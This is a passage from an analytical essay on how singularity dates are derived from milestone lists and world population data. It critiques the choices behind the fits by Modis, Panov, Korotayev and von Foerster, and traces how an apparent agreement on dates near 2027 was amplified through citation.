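Modis used the same assumption to combine his thirteen lists. He reasoned that if one author names more milestones than another for the same period, each of that author's milestones must be less important. He therefore rescaled the lists to give equal total complexity over equal periods. He then plotted them together and concluded that the thirteen sources corroborated one another.

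Some of that agreement comes from the rescaling. In a list whose successive gaps shrink by a factor of 2.13, the last gap accounts for (2.13 − 1)/2.13, or 53 percent, of the total complexity. Giving two such lists equal totals therefore almost guarantees that they agree at the recent end. Their curves could still have differed in steepness, so the graph contains some information. But over billions of years, almost any list with shrinking gaps gives a similar line on a logarithmic plot.

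A better test would have been to fit each list separately and publish all the dates. Modis mentions that lists with few points "generally gave much poorer agreement" when analysed individually, but he reports only one of these fits. It is for Coren's critical transitions, where the logistic curve peaked around 1860. He considered this exceptionally good agreement with his own date of 1990, given how few points Coren had, but added that it must be fortuitous.

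### Panov's oxygen crisis

Panov dates the oxygen crisis, when oxygen from bacteria poisoned much of the existing life, to 1.5 billion years ago. Geologists now generally put the Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen first built up in the atmosphere, at about 2.4 billion years ago.

| Date of the oxygen crisis | Gap from the origin of life | Gap to the Cambrian explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion years ago | 2.5 billion years | 0.95 billion years |
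| 2.4 billion years ago | 1.6 billion years | 1.85 billion years |

Panov's date makes the first gap 2.6 times as long as the second, close to his overall ratio of 2.67, but the newer date makes the second gap longer than the first. Korotayev's equation gives 2.65 billion years for the first gap, so the 1.6 billion years that follow from the newer date would be the worst fit in the list. The change in date is also twice the 30 percent error that Panov allows. Panov multiplied the first gap by 2.67 to estimate that chemical evolution before life took 6.7 billion years, and the newer date would reduce that estimate to 4.3 billion.

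Panov may have meant something other than the first rise of oxygen. He calls the event the "Neoproterozoic revolution", although the Neoproterozoic began only a billion years ago, and his description includes the spread of cells with nuclei and of multicellular life, which happened later. The lists in Modis's collection date the rise of oxygen to anywhere from 1.2 to 2.5 billion years ago, depending on the source and the stage they describe. Nothing suggests that Panov picked a date to suit his curve, but with so many defensible dates available, it isn't very impressive that one of them fits.

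This weakens the claim that one rule has held for four billion years, but the singularity date hardly depends on events that old.

### One list, four singularity dates

Panov's more recent entries also require a choice of dates. His Russian list dates the start of the modern period to between 1450 and 1550, and the age of steam to between 1830 and 1840, so the gap between them could be anything from 280 to 390 years. Fitting this gap exactly to Korotayev's curve would put the endpoint in 2046 if the gap were the shortest possible and in 2139 if it were the longest. Korotayev sensibly chose the midpoints of the date ranges.

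The fitting method matters more. Panov numbers his milestones, giving each a fixed position in the sequence, and looks for the endpoint that makes the sequence most regular. Korotayev ignores the numbers and checks only whether each gap between milestones has the right length for the time left before the endpoint. The next table shows the results of applying both methods to Panov's midpoints, using least squares on a logarithmic scale, with and without the 1991 collapse of the Communist bloc as a milestone.

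| What the method fits | Without 1991 | With 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of each milestone (Panov) | 1987 | 2006 |
| Length of each gap (Korotayev) | 2058 | 2028 |

The dates in the last column are within two years of the published ones, 2004 and 2027. Panov's English list stops at 1950, but Korotayev says the calculation behind 2004 included 1991, and the table supports that.

The four dates span 71 years, although all four lists share the same first nineteen milestones. Adding 1991 moves the date later under Panov's method, partly because the endpoint must come after the last milestone. Under Korotayev's method, adding 1991 moves the date earlier, because the 41-year gap is shorter than the previous gaps suggest. An author working in 2005 who got a date of 1987 would presumably have rechecked the list, since that date had already passed, while one who got 2028 would have had less reason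 to do so.

Modis's list is less sensitive to the method. His exponential fit gives a date of about 2021, counted from his last milestone, and Korotayev's fit to the same list gives 2029.

### The last gap and the choice of curve

Modis's list gives a singularity date only if it is fitted with the exponential curve. He preferred the logistic curve, which had a confidence level of 70 percent, compared with 30 percent for the exponential. The confidence level is roughly the chance of getting at least as poor a fit if the curve were correct, so 30 percent doesn't rule out the exponential.

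Modis says the exponential and logistic curves describe the data about equally well except at the most recent point. His list has a gap of 45 years from 1950 to 1995, his date for the Internet and the human genome. The exponential gives 29 years for this gap and the logistic gives 42. Modis supplied the 1995 date himself and, because he had only one entry for it, arbitrarily gave it the average error of the other milestones.

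1983 would also have been a defensible date, because that year the Internet's forerunner adopted the communication protocols that the Internet still uses. The last gap would then be 33 years, which is closer to the exponential.

The peak of the logistic curve also moves as Modis updates his work. In 2002 he put the midpoint at milestone 27.89 out of 28, which he converted to 1990. In his 2025 paper's fit to all his data, the midpoint is at 13.75 out of 14, or about 2016 by the same conversion. The peak moved about 26 years between papers published 23 years apart. Kelly's complaint that the singularity moves with the observer seems to apply to the peak as well.

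### Who decides that a milestone has occurred

Modis's forecasts should provide a test that doesn't depend on fitting past dates. In 2002, his logistic curve put the next three milestones in 2038, 2083 and 2152. His later article moves them to 2033, 2078 and 2146 because it counts the same intervals from 1995 instead of 2000.

The dates in the exponential forecasts arrived first. In a January 2020 update, Modis counted three missed milestones, for 2008, 2015 and 2018, and in the 2022 article he counted five. He wrote that the previous 25 years had brought many small milestones but none comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy, which he took as evidence against a singularity. He expected that the 2033 milestone might combine AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

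Then, in 2025, Modis counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as that milestone, 28 years after the previous one in 1995. The exponential curve had predicted a gap of 13 years and the logistic curve 38, so the logistic prediction was closer, though still ten years too long.

This would be fairly good evidence for the logistic if someone other than Modis had decided what counted as a milestone. His entry for 2023 also includes big data and social media, which had become widespread years earlier. He says he dates milestones by when their impact began to be felt. Facebook reached 100 million users in 2008, so he could have made social media a separate milestone with that date. The first exponential forecast would then have been almost exactly right. A supporter of the exponential could also propose gene editing, mRNA vaccines and other milestones for the later forecast dates. Modis could reasonably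 reject them as too small, but he has no written rule for deciding which milestones are large enough.

For the 2025 paper, Modis also tried to make his selection less personal. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences and received contributions from two of them and from two other scientists. All four saw his list first and each suggested only one or two additions, which he took as tacit approval of the rest. Such approval is much weaker support than four separate lists would be, because people who have seen a list tend to think along the same lines.

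He also added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. A language model is trained on published text, including many popular timelines, so its list partly summarizes other compilers' lists. It is therefore not an independent source, and his editing makes it even less independent.

Modis then repeated the analysis using only the 56 of his 128 milestones that at least two of his contributors mentioned. This moved the predicted date of the next milestone from 2052 to 2050. He acknowledges that the two results are close because the same major events dominate both sets.

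### Researcher degrees of freedom

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn called choices like these *researcher degrees of freedom*. These are decisions about which data to collect, exclude, combine and compare, and researchers often make them only after seeing the data. Simmons and his colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect, in which a standard test should report an effect 5 percent of the time. When the simulated researchers could choose between two outcome measures, add more participants, adjust for gender and drop one of the conditions, they found an effect in 61 percent of the experiments.

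This can happen without dishonesty. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that a researcher may carry out only one analysis and still be misled, because different data would have led to a different analysis. Each decision seems natural at the time. For example, the right widths for Modis's bins became obvious to him only when he looked at the dates.

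Other studies have measured how much such choices matter by giving the same data to many analysts. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for lighter-skinned players.

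In a larger study, Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the teams' 1,253 estimates were significantly negative, 17 percent were significantly positive, and the rest showed no clear effect.

Those analysts all started with the same data, whereas people who compile milestone lists also choose the data. We should therefore expect the singularity dates from different lists to differ by decades even if there is a real law.

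Random choices would scatter the dates, so flexible choices can explain agreement only if authors have a result in mind or publish mainly the results that match. There is little sign of this in Korotayev's case. He explained his choices, applied the same equation to both lists and was surprised by how close the results were. But he had already analysed Modis's list and expected Panov's to give a fairly similar equation. If leaving out 1991 had given him 2058, no one, including Korotayev, can know whether he would have accepted that date or noticed that the Russian version had one more milestone.

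### Fixing the rules in advance

Medical researchers often deal with this problem by publishing their plan before they collect the data. Something similar would be possible here, although it would need new compilers who had not seen the existing charts. The plan could include rules like these:

- An event counts if at least half of a fixed set of reference works include it. The researchers choose the works before opening them.
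- Each event gets the date of its earliest accepted evidence, taken from a named edition of the geological time scale or a named encyclopaedia.
- Two events form one milestone only if the reference works treat them as parts of the same change. Being close together on a logarithmic scale is not enough.
- Every list stops at the same year, perhaps 1950, so that nobody has to judge recent events.
- The equation, the fitting method and the error calculation stay the same for all lists, and the researchers publish every resulting date.

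Some choices would remain, such as whether half is the right threshold. The researchers could try every reasonable combination of these choices and report the whole range of dates. If most combinations gave a date within twenty years of 2030, the choices described above would matter much less. For forecasts, Modis or anyone else could name a panel now and tell it what an event would have to achieve by 2060 to count as a milestone.

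A defender of the lists could reply, with some justification, that these concerns are excessive because the greatest events are hard to miss. On this view, authors may disagree about the first orangutan, but anyone would include the origin of life, farming, writing and the steam engine. In his 2025 list, Modis moves the use of fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* from 555,000 to 300,000, which reverses their order, yet he gets a curve of about the same width as in 2002. The main features of his result evidently don't depend on getting every detail right.

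Modis's sources support this defence only in part. Six of the thirteen lists have entries from the last 5,000 years. All six include writing, if we count Sagan's entry for the alphabet. Only two include agriculture, and only Modis's own list names the Industrial Revolution. Most of the other five are timelines by natural scientists, so lists by historians would probably agree more with each other.

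Authors who agreed completely about which events were important could still count them differently. Modis treats the Internet and AI as separate milestones, and adding AI to his canonical list moves the singularity date, as calculated from the last gap, from 2035 to 2048. An author who saw AI as a later stage of the digital revolution that the Internet began would not add it and would keep 2035.

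## Whether population growth is a separate line of evidence

World population gives a singularity date that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of turning points, because estimating population doesn't require judging which events are important. If population follows a hyperbola with a singularity near 2030, the habits that affect how people choose milestones can't be the reason.

### The doomsday equation

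The best-known fit of this kind is in *Doomsday* (1960), by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Mora and Amiot. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and dropped any they suspected of merely repeating another.

In most species crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. The paper's idea was that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might live better and grow faster. Suppose the growth rate per head is proportional to the population N:

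dN/dt = aN²

Then 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero at some definite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. The solution is the hyperbola N = K/(t* − t). Von Foerster and his students also let the exponent vary, as Korotayev later did with milestones, and found

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7 percent. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Naming a day was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says he wanted people to control population growth before the planet's limits did.

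The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse objects that von Foerster chose an equation that had to end in doomsday, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026). He is partly right, because the equation becomes infinite at t* for any positive exponent. But the fit could have put t* thousands of years away, with an exponent so large that the curve looked like an ordinary exponential. It didn't, so it did show that the growth rate had been rising.

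The date also didn't depend on the year of writing. On a simple hyperbola, the growth rate is one divided by the years left before the singularity, so a population growing at 1.5 percent a year has 67 years left and one growing at 2 percent has 50. Kelly's argument that the singularity moves with the observer is much weaker here, because the time left is calculated from a measured growth rate.

### After 13 November 2026

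The predicted day, November 13, 2026, passed without incident, as UA.News reported in *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). A month earlier, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) put world population at around 8.3 billion, whereas the equation gives about two trillion for the date of that article. Population was 8.06 billion in 2023, so it has since grown by a little under 1 percent a year.

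It is less obvious when the population left the curve, and the following three accounts can all be right. DeGeurin cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. Korotayev treats growth as hyperbolic until the early 1970s. According to Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says population fell behind the forecast only around 1993.

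| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

In 1970 there were about 12 percent more people than the equation gives. On the hyperbola, growth would have risen from 1.8 percent a year in 1970 to 2.7 percent in 1990, but actual growth was about 2 percent in 1970 and falling. The population therefore stopped growing hyperbolically in the 1970s but stayed above the equation's values for some twenty years. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

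*In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (Nautilus, 2026) summarises the economist Javier Birchenall’s essay on the forecast. Birchenall notes that the hyperbola did better than conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. He thinks von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones.

### Why Korotayev counts the match as support

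Korotayev found an endpoint of 2027 and an exponent of 1.01 for Panov's list. Almost sixty years earlier, von Foerster had found 2026.87 and 0.99 from world population data. Korotayev writes both curves as a constant divided by 2027 − t, where t is the year, and says it is "by no means an accident" that they follow the same law.

He is more cautious about the exact year, and in the 2018 paper he attributed much of the closeness of such values to coincidence. The margin of error supports this. If 5.5 years is a standard error, an estimate like von Foerster's would land within half a year of the true endpoint only about 7 percent of the time. So even if both series do end in 2027, such close agreement between the two calculations took luck. A population date of 2021 or 2033 would have supported his argument nearly as well.

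The match also compares a total with a rate, because Korotayev uses the number of people alive but the number of milestones per year. The total number of milestones so far grows much more slowly than a hyperbola, rising by one whenever the time left before the singularity shrinks by the interval ratio.

Korotayev pairs a total with a rate based on work by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer argued in 1993 that if each person has the same chance of inventing something, the growth rate of technology should be proportional to population. If every milestone also multiplies the level of technology by the same factor, milestones per year are proportional to that growth rate, and so to population. The argument is sensible, but it depends on milestones being equal steps, which is close to the assumption that Modis made and couldn't check.

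### Fomin's factor of 2.8

Korotayev also cites Alexey Fomin, who followed up an observation by Kapitza. Fomin calculated that world population multiplies by about 2.8 from each of Panov's milestones to the next.

Fomin's result is largely the same match in another form. Each of Panov's milestones is on average 2.67 times closer to the endpoint than the one before. If population growth is hyperbolic, population is inversely proportional to the time left, so it must grow by the same factor between milestones. Fomin's result therefore follows from the two hyperbolas, to within the accuracy of the data.

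It can still be checked directly against population figures. Korotayev relies mainly on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) fitted curves to a newer reconstruction, the Dutch HYDE database. The next table shows the factor by which population grew between Panov's milestones, calculated by interpolating between the atlas's dates and from Yakovenko's curves.

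| Interval | McEvedy and Jones | Yakovenko |
|---|---|---|
| 8500 BC to 3500 BC | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| 3500 BC to 650 BC | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| 650 BC to AD 515 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 515 to 1500 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1500 to 1835 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 1835 to 1950 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Average factor per interval | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Both averages agree with Fomin, but the individual factors vary a lot, and the largest jump comes in a different interval in each column. An average of this kind depends only on the first and last populations. If there were about five million people in 8500 BC and 2.5 billion in 1950, the average factor over six intervals is about 2.8, whatever happened in between. Since AD 515 the factor has been fairly steady, between 2 and 2.6. Before that, the regularity depends on the reconstruction.

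### How much anyone knows about early populations

World population figures for most of history, including AD 1500, are reconstructions from tax registers, settlement sizes and the amount of farmland, because no one counted the world's people. McEvedy and Jones's figures imply about 10 million people in 3500 BC, whereas Yakovenko's curve gives 40 million. For AD 1, published estimates range from 170 to 400 million.

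Kremer took most of his population figures for the period since 10,000 BC from McEvedy and Jones, so a curve that fits both series has passed only one independent test.

Population estimates may also overlap with the milestone lists. To estimate how many people lived in 5000 BC, a historian has to decide how far farming had spread and how many people it could feed, so the estimate includes a judgement about the Neolithic revolution, one of Panov's milestones. If historians assume that population jumped when farming, cities or iron arrived, the jumps in their estimates can't independently confirm that those were the turning points. This doesn't apply to the last two centuries, when censuses covered more and more of the world.

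### What a correlation of 0.997 adds

Korotayev reports a correlation of r = 0.997 between world population and the rate of Panov's milestones, where 1 means they rise in exact proportion. For a list of purely technological turning points by Grinin and colleagues, the correlation is 0.992. Korotayev expects even the scholars whose theory predicted a correlation to be a little surprised by its strength.

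Two simple hyperbolas with the same endpoint are always exactly proportional, so their correlation is 1. Once the separate fits have both given 2027 as the endpoint, a very high correlation between the curves follows automatically.

Two hyperbolas can be highly correlated even if they end at different dates. At the seven dates in the table above, from 8500 BC to 1950, a perfect hyperbola ending in 2027 has a correlation of 0.998 with one ending in 2050 and 0.986 with one ending in 2100. The values for 1835 and 1950 largely determine these correlations because they are much larger than the rest.

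Two curves can also differ greatly despite a correlation this high. Between 8500 BC and 1500, the rate of milestones on Korotayev's curve for Panov's list rises about 20-fold. Population rose roughly 100-fold by McEvedy and Jones's figures, and 80-fold on Yakovenko's curve. That is four or five times the increase expected if population were proportional to the milestone rate. From 1500 to 1950 the two agree well, with the rate rising sevenfold and population sixfold.

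### A hyperbola only since 1700

Yakovenko's analysis suggests why the agreement is better after 1500. He plots one divided by the population. If population followed a simple hyperbola, this value would fall in a straight line and reach zero at t*, but over the last 12,000 years the plot doesn't form a single straight line.

From 10,000 to 3000 BC, Yakovenko finds roughly exponential growth, with population nearly tripling every 2,800 years. Growth then sped up, and a curve fitted to all the data before 1700 becomes infinite in the year 3130. Around 1700 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and from then until 2000 the data lie close to a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

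Korotayev, by contrast, reports that von Foerster's hyperbola accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation in world population from 1000 to 1970. That figure is a weak test of how well the hyperbola fits the earlier centuries. For the year 1000, von Foerster's equation gives 187 million people, about 30 percent below McEvedy and Jones's estimate of 265 million, but a miss of 78 million barely lowers the percentage when the series ends at 3.7 billion. Further back, the equation gives 95 million for AD 1, where McEvedy and Jones have 170 million, and 16 million for 10,000 BC, where they have 4 million.

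The two views also differ about what people in the past could have predicted. Von Foerster and his students claimed that Elizabeth I, given the population figures of her time, could have forecast doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's figures, a forecaster in 1700 would have put doomsday about 1,100 years too late. In Birchenall's example the forecast is too early, because someone in 200 BC who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. If a single law had governed population all along, these dates should have been much closer together.

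Yakovenko's 2030 is not very secure either. He reports that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, using data up to 2000, tried endpoints of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. The 2040 endpoint thus gave an exponent of almost exactly 1. Yakovenko prefers 2030 because he also wants to fit the slowdown since 2000, using a curve on which population peaks at t* and then declines. The later endpoints don't work with that curve.

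But the curve peaks at 8.23 billion, and DeGeurin's figure of 8.3 billion is already higher. The World Bank series that Yakovenko used runs slightly below others, so it may not have passed 8.23 billion yet, but at current growth it soon will. The United Nations expects population to peak in the mid-2080s. If Yakovenko is wrong about the slowdown, he loses his main reason for choosing 2030 over 2040.

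He also gives 2030 as the year when annual carbon dioxide emissions will peak. His equation for carbon dioxide uses the t* from the population fit, so this date doesn't count as further agreement.

### Two effects of one cause

Population growth and the milestones are not fully separate lines of evidence, by Korotayev's own account. He points out that Panov mentions major technological breakthroughs in seven of the eight milestones after 40,000 BC, and he calls population, technology and complexity "closely related aspects of a single process". Better farming and medicine let more people survive, and more people produce more inventions. If technology drives both population growth and the milestones, faster technological change will appear in both.

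The shared cause here is a real historical change, not a measurement error like the one from the surveyors' faulty tapes. Population data are good evidence that compilers didn't merely imagine the recent acceleration. Census counts don't depend on which events people remember, and they show growth accelerating until the 1960s on a path that, if extended, pointed to a singularity in the first half of this century.

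However, that evidence covers about three centuries, which include only three of Panov's milestones, even counting the one for 1991. The steam engine and modern medicine could have produced hyperbolic growth in both population and inventions from 1700, even if no law connects that growth to the Cambrian explosion. Population data can't cover most of the four billion years in Panov's list, because humans didn't exist yet.

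## Which dates are cited as agreeing

In the abstract of his main paper on the subject, Korotayev gives three singularity dates: 2029 for the Modis–Kurzweil list, 2027 for Panov's list and 2027 for world population. Near the end, he mentions three dates that don't match: 2004 from Panov himself, 2005 for world economic output and 1981 from the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko. Other authors, whom he doesn't mention, have put the date decades later.

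### The less quoted dates

Grinchenko published his calculation in 2001. He divided evolution into stages, each about 15 times shorter than the one before, and took this ratio from theory instead of fitting it to the dates. One of his late stages begins with printing, around 1446, and another with computers, in 1946. With the 500-year gap between them and a ratio of 15.15, the formula for the singularity date gives 1946 + 500/14.15, or 1981.

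Richard Coren's thirteen "critical transitions" end with almost the same two events as Grinchenko's. Modis notes that Coren counted the last two back from 2140, which puts printing in 1445 and digital computing in 1945. Coren presumably chose 2140 because he expected his sequence to lead there. Each of his transitions is on average about 4.5 times closer to that year than the one before, so the formula gives 1945 + 500/3.5, or about 2088. Grinchenko and Coren agree to within a year on printing and on computing, but their singularity dates are more than a century apart because they divided the rest of history more or less finely.

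Dates from economic output are almost as scattered. In 1976 Rein Taagepera analysed world output and got a singularity date of 2005, and thirty years later Korotayev and his colleagues got 2005 again from newer estimates. But in 2020 the economist David Roodman fitted world output since 10,000 BC with a model that allows for random shocks, and his median date was 2047.

The 2005 date is hard to reconcile with Korotayev's theory. He regards population growth and technological change as aspects of a single process, and output depends on both. If one process drives all three, their curves should reach a singularity at the same time, but his output curve does so 22 years before the population curve.

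In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted both population and output, allowing for waves that get shorter as the endpoint approaches, and put the singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. The astrophysicist Laurent Nottale, the palaeontologist Jean Chaline and the economist Pierre Grou had applied a similar method to the main economic crises since the Neolithic and got 2080, give or take thirty years. Johansen and Sornette were struck that a separate analysis of different data was compatible with theirs. The two dates are a few decades later than the ones Korotayev found to agree. Nottale and his colleagues also analysed fossil groups and found different end dates for different lineages, some of them in the past, which doesn't fit easily with a single curve for all life on Earth.

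Korotayev gave two more dates in a 2020 Technology Networks interview, *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, about a study he wrote with Leonid and Anton Grinin. He said that a singularity had already occurred in 2018 and that another would follow in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. The study divides history into four systems of production: hunting and gathering, farming, industry, and a "cyber" system that began in 1955. Each system passes through six phases in stable proportions, so the completed phases can be used to estimate how long the current system will last. The estimate is 135 to 160 years, so the system would end between 2090 and 2115. The 2106 date therefore seems to come from the expected length of the current period rather than from gaps between milestones shrinking to zero. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, call their approach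 one of the options for measuring technological progress.

The next table lists the calculated endpoints, leaving out forecasts and dates of peak growth.

| Singularity date | Author | Data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Grinchenko | stages of evolution | fixed ratio, taken from theory |
| 2004 ± 15 | Panov | his own list | fixed ratio, fitted |
| 2005 | Taagepera | world output | model of population and technology |
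| 2005 | Korotayev and colleagues | world output | hyperbola with exponent 2 |
| 2018 | Korotayev, in the interview | technological turning points | pattern of past acceleration |
| about 2021 | Modis, on a fit he rejected | canonical milestones | exponential in milestone number |
| 2027 | von Foerster and colleagues | world population | hyperbola |
| 2027 | Korotayev | Panov's list | hyperbola |
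| 2029 | Korotayev | Modis–Kurzweil list | hyperbola |
| 2030 | Yakovenko | world population since 1700 | hyperbola |
| 2047 | Roodman | world output | growth with random shocks, median |
| 2052 ± 10 | Johansen and Sornette | population and output | power law with waves |
| 2080 ± 30 | Nottale and colleagues | economic crises | fixed ratio, fitted |
| 2140 | Coren | thirteen transitions | endpoint inferred from his dating |

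These fourteen dates come from only about eight bodies of data, though a supporter of the real-law explanation could find their median, 2027, encouraging. Different methods also give quite different dates for the same data. The dates span 8 years for Modis's list, 23 for Panov's list, 25 for population and 47 for output, counting Johansen and Sornette's date in both of the last two. Two lists with dates two years apart agree much more closely than two analyses of one list usually do.

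Close matches are also easy to find in a set this large. Among fourteen random dates between 1981 and 2140, at least two would fall within two years of each other about 90 percent of the time. Four would fall within three years, like those from 2027 to 2030, only roughly 3 percent of the time. The cluster is probably more than luck, but its four dates aren't separate findings, because Korotayev calculated two of them with the same equation and the other two both come from world population.

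### Peaks and forecasts

Some of the dates that people compare with these don't mark singularities at all.

| Date | Source | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| about 1860 | Modis, from Coren's list | fastest growth of complexity |
| 1973 | Korotayev | population growth begins to leave the hyperbola |
| about 1990 | Modis, from his canonical milestones | fastest growth of complexity |
| 2029 | Kurzweil, in a 2016 forecast | people begin to live forever |
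| 2045 | Kurzweil's 2005 book | profound change through machine intelligence |
| 2106 ± 20 to 30 | Korotayev, in the interview | technological growth changes its pattern |

Korotayev writes that his singularity date, 2029, is identical to the one Kurzweil proposed most recently. He explains in a footnote that Kurzweil's date is for human immortality, which Korotayev thinks can still be considered a sort of singularity. Even if it is, a forecast about medicine doesn't confirm a curve fitted to the spacing of past events.

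He also finds that Grinchenko's 1981 "correlates very well" with 1973, but 1981 is the endpoint of one curve and 1973 is when another began to bend. For population, he puts the bend more than fifty years before the endpoint. If Grinchenko's curve also bent that early, it did so around the 1920s, which doesn't match 1973. The endpoints don't match either, since 1981 is almost half a century before 2027.

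Modis's comparison of 1860 with 1990 at least involves two dates of the same kind, since both are midpoints of logistic curves. The dates are 130 years apart, but both fall near the end of their lists. The midpoint is at milestone 12.83 out of 13 in Coren's list, and within a quarter of a step of the last milestone in Modis's own lists. Modis probably found the results similar because of this agreement in position.

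How an author interprets a singularity date can depend on whether it has already passed, and authors have more freedom when it is still in the future. Grinchenko published his date of 1981 twenty years after it, and Korotayev announced his date of 2018 two years after it. Neither could have called his date the start of an explosion without explaining why nobody had noticed one. Both described the years after their dates as a slowdown.

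### Nazaretyan's three calculations

The best-documented case of an agreement that was exaggerated as it was retold involves Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil. In 2015, Nazaretyan wrote in *Mega-History and the 21st century singularity puzzle* that the three had measured the gaps between major transitions independently, from different sources and with different mathematics. He said they had then extended the curve into the future and reached a "unanimous" result, a singularity around the middle of the century.

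If three people on three continents had calculated the same date separately, that would be remarkable evidence. Nazaretyan concluded from it that a transition comparable to the origin of life would take place this century, and that the astronomer Martin Rees had been too optimistic in giving civilization an even chance of surviving to 2100.

Korotayev checked the three calculations and found that only Panov had calculated a singularity date, but his result was 2004. Snooks had not tried to calculate one, and Kurzweil had not fitted one because he still believed that the acceleration was exponential.

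Panov's 2005 paper gives the date as 2004 ± 15, and even the upper end of that range, 2019, is well before mid-century. Nazaretyan could easily have noticed this, since his article reproduces a graph from that paper.

Snooks doesn't support the claim indirectly either. He proposed that each gap is a third as long as the one before. Applying that ratio to the last gap in Panov's list gives a singularity date of 1991 + 41/2, or about 2012, while the last gap in Modis's list gives about 2018. According to Harper's review, Snooks argues that the long trend is exponential, which would mean there is no singularity date.

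Kurzweil did not get 2045 by fitting his milestones, and he took from Modis the list that Korotayev analysed. The American calculation that Nazaretyan cites therefore rests partly on a list compiled in Geneva by Modis, who rejected the singularity.

The claim may have seemed plausible because each part is close to something true. All three men wrote about accelerating history, Panov calculated a date, and Kurzweil named one near mid-century. Nazaretyan presented these as three calculations of the same date. In a 2017 version that Korotayev quotes, he softened the wording slightly, calling the result "nearly unanimous" if one ignores the individual interpretations. Johansen and Sornette had published a calculation that did point to mid-century, but Nazaretyan doesn't cite it in the 2015 article.

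### How the agreement has been repeated

A similar change has happened to Korotayev's own result, despite his correction. In the slides for his talk *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, Korotayev (2017) showed both Panov's date of 2004 and his own date of 2029. When he published the analysis in the *Journal of Big History* the next year, he gave Panov's list a date of 2027 in the abstract and explained that Panov had not used the equation behind it. This was accurate, but it left out Panov's own date.

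Korotayev and LePoire also dropped the explanation when they summarised their 2020 book. They describe the fit that ends in 2029 as similar to an "earlier independent analysis" by Panov. Panov did compile his list independently, but Korotayev did the analysis that gave 2027. A reader of the summary would naturally conclude that Panov had calculated a similar date himself.

Kurzweil and Modis can serve as an example of either agreement or disagreement. Korotayev joins their names in the "Modis–Kurzweil" list, whereas *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* uses them to illustrate "widely differing predictions" about technology. Both descriptions are fair, because Kurzweil and Modis used the same milestones but expected opposite things to happen next.

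In 2025, Akaev and colleagues used the agreeing dates to support their forecast of human-level AI between 2027 and 2029. Their references include Panov's 2005 article, which gives 2004, and the study that Korotayev was discussing when he gave the dates 2018 and 2106, but their abstract mentions only the dates that match. Abstracts are short, but these omissions matter because the dates would not have matched if they had used 2004 or 2018 as the evolutionary date.

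The AI forecast may not be independent either. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI for 2029, and Akaev and his colleagues cite two of his books. If their forecast draws heavily on his, Kurzweil helped popularise both of the dates whose agreement they find surprising.

### Citation distortion

In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the claim that, in one muscle disease, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease builds up in patients' muscles and damages the muscle. He mapped 675 citations among 242 papers. Four early papers with supporting data received 94 percent of the citations to the original evidence, while six papers with data that weakened or contradicted the claim received the other 6 percent.

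Greenberg called this *citation bias*. He also described *amplification*, in which reviews and other papers without new data repeat a claim until it looks well supported, and *invention*, in which authors cite a hypothesis as fact. None of this requires dishonesty. An author who wants a reference for a familiar claim will probably pick a paper that others have already cited for it.

In the literature on singularity dates, 2027 and 2029 appear in the abstract, while Grinchenko's 1981 and the output date of 2005 appear only in a footnote or the closing pages. Korotayev's one analysis has appeared as slides, a journal article, a book chapter, a reprint and a summary, so someone counting search results could mistake it for five sources. Snooks has been credited with a calculation he never made, based on his work on acceleration.

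This case differs from Greenberg's because he could compare the claim with experiments that contradicted it, whereas no experiment shows when history should end. Korotayev also deserves credit for reporting several of the dates that don't fit, in his footnotes and his reply to Nazaretyan. Many readers would not otherwise know about them.

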